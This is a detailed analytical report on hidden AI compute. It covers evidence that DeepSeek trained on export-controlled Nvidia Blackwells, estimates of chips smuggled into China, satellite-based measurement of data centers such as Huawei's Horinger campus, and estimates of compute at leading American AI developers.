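In February 2026, before V4 came out, a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its new model on Blackwells, the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper. The United States does not allow Nvidia to ship Blackwells to China. The official thought the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia but would not say how the government got this information, Arab News reported. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond. Nvidia had earlier called a press account of a scheme to smuggle Blackwells to DeepSeek "farfetched."

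Technical evidence followed in November, with Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026). A developer begins training by filling a model with random numbers, whose pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training alters the numbers but leaves traces of them in the finished weights. Unemployment Labs searched for the chip layouts and starting values that would reproduce those traces. V3 matched Hopper, as DeepSeek had reported, and both V4 models matched Blackwell. The method was also right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

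This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells, and slightly weaker evidence that it did the whole training run on them, because a chip left the traces when it created the starting weights. The traces also cannot show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got to use them. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, considers smuggling likely, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds signs in trade statistics that many restricted chips have reached China. But *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials were concerned that Chinese companies had used a gap in the rules to buy Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries.

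The government has not acted on its suspicions about DeepSeek. In 2025, a committee of US agencies approved adding the company to the Entity List, which would require American suppliers to get a license before selling to it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that, as of June 2026, the administration had delayed the listing to avoid friction with Beijing.

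### Why both explanations are partly right

The evidence suggests that DeepSeek trained V3 with better methods, on chips it could have bought legally. The reported training run is the right size for the model, and nobody has produced evidence of a larger one. DeepSeek very probably had many more chips than the 2,048 used in that run, and the extra chips would have helped it develop those methods.

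For V4, restricted chips were probably important too, but they do not change the estimates of algorithmic progress much, because the FLOP in a training run depends on the model and the text, not on the chips. Blackwells let DeepSeek finish sooner or with fewer chips.

Even a large hidden stock of chips would probably leave DeepSeek well behind. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro's training run needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells. If these were only 4 percent of DeepSeek's chips, the same share as V3's cluster in the SemiAnalysis count, the whole stock would be about 140,000 H100e, at roughly 2.5 H100e per Blackwell. That would be 8 percent of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025, which is too little to change when a capability first appears anywhere.

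If one of DeepSeek's published methods halves the compute a capability requires, and the leading company adopts it, the capability arrives about five months earlier, the same as if that company had doubled its compute. The shift is smaller if the company already knew the method. CSIS found that American companies had independently discovered some of DeepSeek's techniques without publishing them.

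## Smuggled chips and the size of China's computing stock

DeepSeek is one buyer in a much larger trade. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the AI computing power in the country. The true number could easily be half or twice as large.

### From known cases to a total

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain outside China and then reach a user inside China. Epoch AI calls these steps diversion and resale, and used each one to make a separate estimate of the total smuggled.

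Epoch AI listed 12 cases of diversion from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts that had clearly failed. The smallest involved a college student with six chips. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for almost 90 percent of that. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at the company's sites, and Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as diverted.

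The Supermicro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, but alleges that most of the front company's orders went there. Epoch AI therefore models the value of the servers sent to China as a range from $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. It also allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, and assumes that only about 80 percent of what prosecutors and journalists allege is accurate.

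The next correction, for smuggling that is never detected, is much larger and raises the estimate. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and reporters have found 25 percent of all smuggling, with a 90 percent range from 10 to 80 percent. The guess draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Epoch AI expects a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes that person's earlier deals.

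A hand calculation gives nearly the same answer as the model. Suppose three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. With the smaller cases, that makes about 191,000 H100e, or 153,000 after the 80 percent correction for accuracy. Dividing by the detection rate gives

153,000 / 0.25 = 612,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain number, gives a median of about 530,000 and a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. In the hand calculation, detection rates of 80 and 10 percent give 190,000 and 1.5 million. Almost the entire range therefore comes from a single guess about how much smuggling goes undetected.

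The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers for that year, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Near the middle of both ranges, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips a year. A few large sellers can greatly change the total. One reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips in about three months of 2025, while the United States was blocking sales of the H20. After adding chips that buyers import without a dealer, Epoch AI gets a median of 700,000 H100e.

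The final estimate of 660,000 is an average of the two simulations, with more weight on the diversion simulation. Its 90 percent range, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is narrower than either simulation's because averaging lets an overestimate in one cancel an underestimate in the other. That is only justified if the errors are unrelated. They may be related, because five of the cases are on both lists and some of the servers that reporters saw on sale in 2025 may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published range.

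### How much the other estimates add

The first well-known estimate came from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000. Its model had two routes. In one, shell companies resell small batches, and in the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy in bulk and send some of the chips on to China. As a rough check, CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces. These implied about 100,000 H100s in stock, though sellers may well advertise chips they do not have.

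In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zakaria used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a new simulation for 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Zakaria | to end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
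| Epoch AI, diversion only | to end of 2025 | 530,000 H100e | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale only | to end of 2025 | 700,000 H100e | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | to end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they are closely related. Zakaria's total includes the CNAS figure, Epoch AI modeled its resale estimate on CNAS's work, and all three rely on many of the same news stories. They also change together when a new case appears. For example, the Supermicro indictment alone raised Zakaria's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

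Part of the remaining disagreement is over which chips the smugglers carried. Zakaria counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100e. But CNAS assumed that about a third were older A100s, which Epoch AI calculates would reduce the total to roughly 103,000 H100e. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 280,000 chips and assumes that about half were Blackwells, which brings the total to 480,000 H100e. By its estimates, the number of smuggled chips rose 1.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, while their computing power tripled.

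Customs records are a more independent source. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares what the two countries recorded for 2024 and 2025. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, but Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. An exporter breaking the rules has a reason to mislabel a shipment. The importer has less to hide, because selling restricted chips is legal in China. At the average price in the Supermicro case ($2.5 billion for 141,000 H100e), the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 180,000 H100e, or a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate, through Malaysia alone.

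The gap could also have innocent causes. Customs offices often record imports by where the goods were made but exports by where they are going next, so a Malaysian server shipped through Singapore can appear in China's imports from Malaysia without appearing in Malaysia's exports to China. Adding the 180,000 to the known cases could also count some chips twice, because Megaspeed's data centers are in Malaysia and its missing chips may be part of the same gap.

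C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used procurement and shipping records to identify 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutes, most of which have ties to the government and the defense industry. It also found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that had gone through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Together, the chips and shipments are worth about half a percent of the Malaysian trade gap. They are good evidence of who buys the chips and how they travel, but there are far too few of them to estimate a national total.

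Better records in the transit countries would improve estimates of smuggling the most, since they would replace part of the guess about how much of it is detected. Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025. In October 2026 it seized servers that the shipper had declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). But CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that a Malaysian minister has acknowledged that officials lack proper records of who buys chips in the country.

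### China's total computing stock

Zakaria's article was mainly an attempt to count all the computing power available to China, from every source.

| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
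| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

About 1.8 million H100e of this is inside China. Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling raises the figure to 2.0 million, of which smuggled chips make up a third.

A day later, Corvino, in *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, reached almost the same total by adding up the computing power that Chinese companies and agencies use. Running chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other applications would keep about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Corvino assumed that chips deployed for this work are busy 55 percent of the time, which implies 431,000 of them. Training would take another 128,000. Corvino scaled up that estimate from DeepSeek-V3's published chip-hours and added 50 percent for suspected underreporting. Together, these uses require about 558,000 H100e. Corvino then assumed that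 only 20 percent of China's chips are operating at any moment, which implies a total of 2.8 million H100e.

The match between the two ChinaTalk estimates is probably mostly luck, even though the writers did not compare numbers until they had finished. Corvino's method gives 1.9 million if 30 percent of the fleet is operating and 5.6 million if 10 percent is. The method also appears to count idle time twice, because the 431,000 inference chips already include idle ones and the 20 percent accounts for them again. Only about 270,000 H100e, including those used for training, are working at an average moment, and dividing that by 0.2 gives 1.4 million. Even the 20 percent seems too low, because buyers pay smugglers up to twice the manufacturer's price, and people do not usually pay that much for chips and then leave four out of five idle.

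Chips rented in foreign data centers are the largest and least certain item in Zakaria's count. Chinese companies can rent chips abroad that they could not legally import, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that this is legal under American law. Rented chips therefore count as undisclosed compute, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its smuggling estimate. In one $1.2 billion deal, Tencent arranged to use 15,000 Blackwell chips in Japan, equivalent to about 37,500 H100e.

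King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to estimate the range. King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025 and subtracted chips belonging to companies that do not rent them out, chips sold to China and chips reserved for the leading American developers. That left about 9 million that China could in principle have rented. Press reports of deals supported only about 670,000, and King thinks the true number is probably near that. Cloud companies have not published a total.

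Zakaria doubts that Chinese developers can do large-scale training on rented chips, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems wrong, because although training needs fast connections between the chips in a cluster, the cluster can be far from the people running it. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers.

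That supply may become less reliable. With new American chip controls possible, banks have held up about half the financing deals for planned data centers in Malaysia, according to Teoh (2026) in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*.

### The claim of 6,000 times more computing power

In April 2026 the South China Morning Post suggested that China might have a "dark pool" of computing power thousands of times larger than public lists show. The Star in Malaysia also ran the article, as *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). The article compared China's total on the TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers, with an official national total of 1,882 exaflops (1.882 × 10^21 operations a second), which a vice minister had announced that week.

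The two figures measure different kinds of arithmetic. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), the official total is for FP16, which uses 16-bit numbers that AI chips can process very quickly. The TOP500 uses 64-bit numbers, which take much more work but are often needed for scientific simulations. According to the article itself, 1,882 exaflops would be between 120 and 230 by the TOP500's standard. That reduces the ratio from 6,000 to roughly 400 to 700.

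Most of the remainder comes from the list's coverage. The TOP500 ranks individual supercomputers whose owners choose to take part, and Chinese institutions had stopped submitting their most advanced ones. In June, TOP500 (2026) ranked a previously unlisted machine in Shenzhen first, at 2.2 exaflops, about seven times the computing power of all the Chinese entries in the April comparison combined.

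By the same reasoning, the United States has an even bigger dark pool. King estimates that major American cloud companies own around 16 million H100e of chips, or nearly 16,000 exaflops in the Chinese format, compared with 1.8 exaflops for the fastest American machine on the TOP500.

Converted to H100e, the official total is close to analysts' counts. An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10^15 FP16 operations a second, so the 1,882 exaflops reported for the end of March are equivalent to 1.9 million H100e. For the end of 2025, the date closest to the analysts' counts, CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives 1.59 million petaflops, or 1.6 million H100e if it also refers to FP16. This is slightly less than the 1.8 to 2.0 million that analysts count inside the country.

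The official figures are still a weak check, since it is unclear whether they include smuggled chips. They have also grown suspiciously fast. The total was 780,000 petaflops in August 2025, according to China Daily's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). To double that by December, China would have needed to install about 800,000 H100e in a few months, nearly half of what Zakaria counted inside the country. Officials more likely changed what they counted or received reports from more data centers.

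### What the smuggled chips are worth in time

If a third of the chips in China are smuggled, they multiply the country's stock by 1.5. By the date-shift formula, at 4.5-fold annual growth, this is worth

ln 1.5 / ln 4.5 = 0.27 years,

or about three months. Epoch AI's 90 percent range corresponds to anything from just under two months to just over six. If compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, the central figure rises to about five months and the range to between three and ten.

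This estimates how much sooner China's total stock reaches a given size. A single developer may gain much less, because the smuggled chips have many owners. For example, CNAS describes an order of 2,400 H100s, which Epoch AI says was for an appliance company. Chips spread among universities, appliance makers and small cloud companies can't be used for one large training run unless somebody brings them together.

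On the other hand, smuggled chips are better for training than most of the chips China can get legally. About half of its legal imports, measured in H100e, are H20s and a similar AMD chip, which it bought after the United States tightened its controls in 2023. Only about 217,000 H100e are earlier Nvidia and AMD chips designed for training. For a developer that would train only on Nvidia and AMD training chips, and only inside China, smuggling would have quadrupled the national supply of suitable chips, a gain of about 11 months. This is an extreme case, since some developers can use Huawei's chips. Including Zakaria's 1.03 million H100e of rented chips in the suitable supply brings the multiple back down to 1.5 and the gain to about three months. If every chip available to China counts, including those made at home, the gain from smuggling is only about two months.

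The formula also assumes that smuggling grows as fast as the rest of China's stock, which is far from certain. Part of the increase in smuggling in 2025 came from the restriction on H20s, and investigators have since broken up several large operations. If smuggling fell, China's own factories would struggle to make up the difference. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

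The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the smuggled chips amount to only roughly 3 percent. That world total covers just five chip designers, and Huawei is the only Chinese one (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). By Zakaria's count, the other Chinese designers add only about 200,000 H100e, or 1 percent.

If one company had all 660,000 smuggled H100e, it would have about as much compute as xAI had at the end of 2025, and less than 40 percent of OpenAI's estimated stock. Even with 1.6 million, the top of Epoch AI's range, it would be slightly behind OpenAI. Smuggling on this scale is therefore unlikely to change when a dangerous capability first appears anywhere.

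That could change if the Chinese government took control of every AI chip in the country and managed to use them all together. It would then have about 2.0 million H100e, or 1.2 times OpenAI's estimated stock, a lead of little more than a month. Adding the chips rented abroad would extend the lead to between four and five months, but only while their foreign owners kept them running.

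## Horinger and the satellite survey of data centers

AI chips need a building, a power supply and a lot of cooling, and much of the power and cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Outsiders can therefore estimate a site's computing power without the owner's help. One of the most detailed estimates so far covers a campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that the campus has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data center.

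### Measuring a data center from outside

The Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye first worked out which buildings were likely to hold AI chips. Modern AI servers can draw more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so a building full of these servers needs rows of cooling equipment on its roof or beside it. The North zone had very little cooling equipment, so they left it out. That left four buildings that looked complete, two in the South zone and two in the West.

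The next step was to estimate how much heat the equipment on those four buildings could remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the model for this, which is based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. A unit's capacity depends on its type, its size, and the number and width of its fans. From this Epoch AI estimates the site's IT power, the electricity its computing hardware can draw:

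IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. For the four buildings at Horinger, the result was 286 megawatts (MW).

A finished building may still be empty, so Cottier and Bye also looked for signs of activity. One image showed what appeared to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had colored "ghosts" around them, which appear when the blades are turning as the satellite takes the picture. Three of the four buildings showed signs like these, and Cottier and Bye expected the fourth to start operating by December 2026.

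Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated record of each building, also adjusts for empty racks. Rack occupancy in the area is reportedly about 76 percent, which reduces the 286 MW to about 217 MW in use. Excluding the fourth building lowers that figure to about 170 MW.

### From megawatts to chips

Satellite images don't show which chips are inside the buildings. Cottier and Bye inferred the type from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips start work four months after Huawei sells them. On that basis, the three working buildings contain about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and networking. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, and the whole site comes to 81,000 H100e.

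The 90 percent interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, partly because the power estimate is uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The cooling model can be very accurate when the equipment is identified correctly. For a Google building in Omaha, it gave 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. But when Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model gave an impossible 1.5 GW for a single building.

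A mistake about the chips could change the estimate more. Cottier and Bye compared Horinger, which has about 480 H100e per megawatt, with Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Memphis, Tennessee, which has about 1,180. If Horinger's 170 MW ran the Nvidia chips used at Colossus 2, the site would have about 200,000 H100e, well above the top of the published interval. A building full of smuggled Nvidia chips could therefore look the same from above as a similar building full of Huawei chips but have about 2.5 times as much computing power.

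There is no particular reason to suspect this at Horinger, where Huawei has an obvious source of chips. Cottier and Bye also checked whether Huawei had made enough chips. It had sold 907,000 of the 910C by the end of March 2026, so the site would need only about 11 percent of them.

The estimate for Colossus 2 is firmer because its owner has published chip numbers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses a SpaceX stock-market filing, which implies at least 830 MW of server power by June 2026. Adding Epoch AI's standard 14 percent for other computing equipment gives 946 MW. The visible cooling could support about 850 MW, and the site's gas turbines about 900 MW. The three figures are within about 11 percent of one another, which supports the method, though Epoch AI already had the filing when it made the other two estimates.

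At 946 MW, the American site Colossus 2 had 1.112 million H100e, about 14 times as much as Huawei's Horinger site. Horinger therefore has an estimated 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, with a range of 3 to 13 percent that reflects only the uncertainty about Horinger. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million H100e, which lowers the central estimate to 5.5 percent.

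Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a 14-fold gap equals a little over two years of growth. However, neither site's capacity is a good guide to one developer's compute, because three companies share Colossus 2 and Horinger probably serves many customers.

Satellite images can also give some warning of growth. In August 2026 only one more building was under construction at Horinger. Earlier buildings took about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, so Epoch AI expects this one to open in February 2028 and bring the site to 141,000 H100e. Huawei could still add computing power without any visible construction by putting better chips in its existing buildings.

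### The wider survey

Horinger is one entry in a public survey that Epoch AI began with 13 sites, all in the United States. By the end of November 2026 the survey covered 99 sites, with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts.

Epoch AI usually starts with a company announcement, a news story or an existing database, then uses images and permits to find the exact place. The *New York Times*, for example, reported that Amazon was building data centers in Mississippi. Researchers searched satellite images of one county, found a large area of newly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. Sometimes the researchers find sites they weren't looking for, as when they searched for part of a Meta data center in Ohio and found others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

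Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. In the United States, permits can also show the number and size of the generators, because owners need permission to run diesel engines, which pollute the air. Many other countries don't publish such permits.

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its survey covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The world total comes from estimates of chip sales, so the share can be calculated without knowing where the chips the survey missed are.

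The other half is mostly unlisted rather than secret. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported coverage of about 27 percent in July, from more than 60 sites. By mid-September it was 44 percent, from 86 sites, according to Epoch AI. Developers could not have built that much in two months, so most of the increase must have come from researchers adding sites to the survey or revising their estimates.

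The survey excludes some of what remains by design. It mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and it usually includes only those planned to reach at least about 100 MW at full size, though Epoch AI uses a lower threshold outside the United States. It may also miss sites that no news story or database mentions. Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

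Even when researchers find and measure a site, they may not know who uses it, which makes it hard to estimate how much compute a particular developer has. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another campus in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 123,000 H100e. VNET, a Chinese data center company, runs the campus, but Epoch AI can only speculate that ByteDance owns and uses the chips.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images have limited value for tracking computing power, because it is hard to work out the number of chips, their type or their power use from them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* replies that images can still verify construction and give a rough idea of capacity. Its two case studies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one at the first Colossus site, found inconsistencies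 between company announcements and what was visible on the ground. The Horinger study partly supports both sides, since the images gave a usable estimate of power but the chip type had to come from sales data.

### Signs that grow with size

A larger site is easier to find because it draws more electricity, gives off more heat and takes up more land. It also needs more chips, and large orders are hard to keep quiet. TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center it was building in Inner Mongolia. The information came from people familiar with the plan and was reported before there was a working cluster for satellites to detect.

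The table shows how much power a stock of 100,000 H100e would need at each site if its owner divided it up.

| Number of sites | Power per site, chips as at Colossus 2 | Power per site, chips as at Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 MW | 210 MW |
| 10 | 9 MW | 21 MW |
| 100 | 0.9 MW | 2 MW |

Smaller facilities, at the lower end of this range, may occupy existing buildings or be in the middle of a city, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and may lack the visual features that make large campuses recognizable. An analyst might see nothing unusual even in a clear photograph of one.

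Dividing a stock of chips among several sites used to make training much less efficient, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, but this loss of efficiency is shrinking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that improved methods could let several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large training run together, and concludes that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

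More sites also mean more chances of being caught. If searchers have a chance s of finding each of n sites, and the chances are independent, they will find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − s)^n.

Suppose investigators would find a single large site 80 percent of the time. Ten smaller sites, each with a 15 percent chance of being found, would be just as likely to reveal the project. If each had only a 5 percent chance, the overall chance would fall to 40 percent. Dispersal therefore helps the owner only if each site becomes much harder to find. Investigators who found one of the ten sites would also still have nine to look for, although they would know that the project existed and have somewhere to start.

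The smallest sites matter little for timeline forecasts unless an agreement is holding the leading developers back. A site at Epoch AI's usual threshold of 100 MW would have about 118,000 H100e if it used the same chips as Colossus 2, or around 7 percent of OpenAI's estimated stock at the end of 2025.

### What an empty search is worth

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a country has a covert site, and a search finds nothing. If the search had an 80 percent chance of finding a site that exists, the formula applied to the inspections in Iraq lowers the observer's estimate to

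0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.92,

or about 2 percent.

With a detection probability of only 30 percent, the estimate falls to 0.07 / 0.97, or about 7 percent. The observer therefore needs a realistic figure for the detection probability.

Epoch AI's 46 percent coverage is a poor estimate of the chance that a covert project would be found. Epoch AI finds most sites through announcements and news reports, which a covert project would try to avoid, so its chance of finding one could be much lower. But it has not tried to list every data center, and an intelligence agency could search more thoroughly, with better images and other sources.

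Searching again helps only if the second search can find what the first one missed. If three independent searches, each with a 30 percent chance of success, all found nothing, the observer's estimate would fall from 10 percent to just under 4. But if the first search failed because the building had no visible cooling equipment, new photographs from the same angle will probably fail too. Power records or thermal images would be more useful.

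A single detection probability also doesn't distinguish between large and small sites. Suppose the initial 10 percent consists of a 5 percent chance of a large site, which the search would find 80 percent of the time, and a 5 percent chance of a small one, which it would find 30 percent of the time. After an empty search, the chance of a large site is about 1 percent and the chance of a small one is still nearly 4 percent. The observer can't rule out a covert project, but any such project is now much less likely to be big enough to invalidate a forecast.

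A list of declared data centers would make undeclared ones easier to find. If a country had declared all its sites to a treaty partner, an unfamiliar building with cooling towers would be a reason to ask questions. Without a list, the building looks like any other uncatalogued data center, and a public survey adds dozens of those every year.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Inspectors could avoid much of this uncertainty by tracking chips from the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends focusing on this rather than on finding secret data centers. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors would have far fewer places to watch. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate, and a record of them remains useful even if their owner spreads them across many buildings.

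The record would start with a count of the chips, based on declarations and inspections or on monitoring of the factories. Inspectors would then have to make sure that the chips stayed where they were. They could use visits and security cameras, which need no new technology but require access to the data centers. Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its replies would show the maximum distance between the chip and each server. Each chip would need a secret digital key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. This method therefore requires better protection against tampering than current chips have.

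Inspectors could also track the supply of components. The main limit on Huawei's chip output is currently its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that holds a model's weights while an AI chip runs. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory as China produced for it in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. An outsider who knew the memory supply could therefore estimate the maximum number of new chips without finding any data centers.

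The main weakness is that the record would start late, after smugglers have already brought an estimated 660,000 H100e into China. A government could also refuse to open its own chip factories, and outsiders would again have to estimate production from indirect evidence. Searching for buildings does not depend on the chips' history and needs much less cooperation.

Combining chip records with a satellite search would be better than relying on either, because searchers could use the records to estimate how much computing power to look for, and the search would make it difficult to keep a large stock together. Suppose the records left 660,000 H100e unaccounted for, all as efficient as the chips at Colossus 2, and a satellite search could reliably find any site above 100 MW. To run all the missing chips at sites below that size, their owner would need at least six. If searchers had an independent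 30 percent chance of finding each of six sites, they would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one.

This calculation assumes that one owner controls all the missing chips, although smuggled chips have many owners. If a government hid only a seventh of the missing chips, in a single site of about 80 MW, the same search would find the site 30 percent of the time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also favors monitoring both chips and data centers, although it expects the chip records to be more reliable.

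## Unreleased models and undisclosed compute at American AI companies

The largest body of hidden compute is lawful and belongs to well-known companies. At the end of 2025, Google and Meta owned about 7.3 million H100e between them, 11 times the estimated stock of smuggled chips in China. Neither company publishes how much of its compute its frontier AI researchers can use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a first guess of roughly half.

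### Estimating a company's compute

OpenAI rents nearly all of its computing power from cloud companies. In 2025 it disclosed how much electrical power its data centers could draw: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an expected 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these figures into chips. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips on long contracts, so the chips it added each year probably resembled what Nvidia was selling at the time. By the end of 2025 that meant about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell. Including its share of the server and networking, a Hopper draws 1.453 kilowatts and counts as one H100e, while a Blackwell draws 2.090 kilowatts and counts as 2.53. The mix therefore provides

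(1.48 × 1 + 2.53) / (1.48 × 1.453 + 2.090) = 0.945 H100e per kilowatt.

Epoch AI's central figure for OpenAI's power, after small corrections, is 1,950 MW, which gives 1.84 million H100 equivalents. Epoch's published median is slightly lower, at 1.74 million, probably because the full model includes some older, less efficient chips.

The 90 percent interval runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The estimate is uncertain partly because OpenAI may have been counting the power for cooling as well as for computing, though Epoch AI gives this only a 10 percent chance. As a check, OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at market rental prices implies 1.64 million H100e.

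The best figure for Anthropic comes from its competitor OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. That implies between 1.1 and 1.3 million H100e, depending on how many of Anthropic's chips were Amazon's less power-efficient Trainium2. OpenAI could be biased, and the memo doesn't fit the spending reports very well. It implies that Anthropic had 74 percent as much power as OpenAI, but Anthropic's cloud bill was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips. An Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, accounts for about 470,000 H100e by itself, so the total is unlikely to be far below a million.

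Google's AI compute is harder to estimate, because the company owns far more chips than its AI developers use. Of its roughly 5 million H100e, perhaps 4 million were running at the end of 2025. Google has said about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. But some of that half runs Google DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, and some of the other half goes to recommending videos and selecting advertisements.

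| Developer | Estimated compute, end of 2025 (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google's total stock and its statement about cloud use |
| Anthropic | 1.1 to 1.3 million | OpenAI's memo to investors |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Its known data centers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Probably less than OpenAI | Meta's total stock of 2.3 million |

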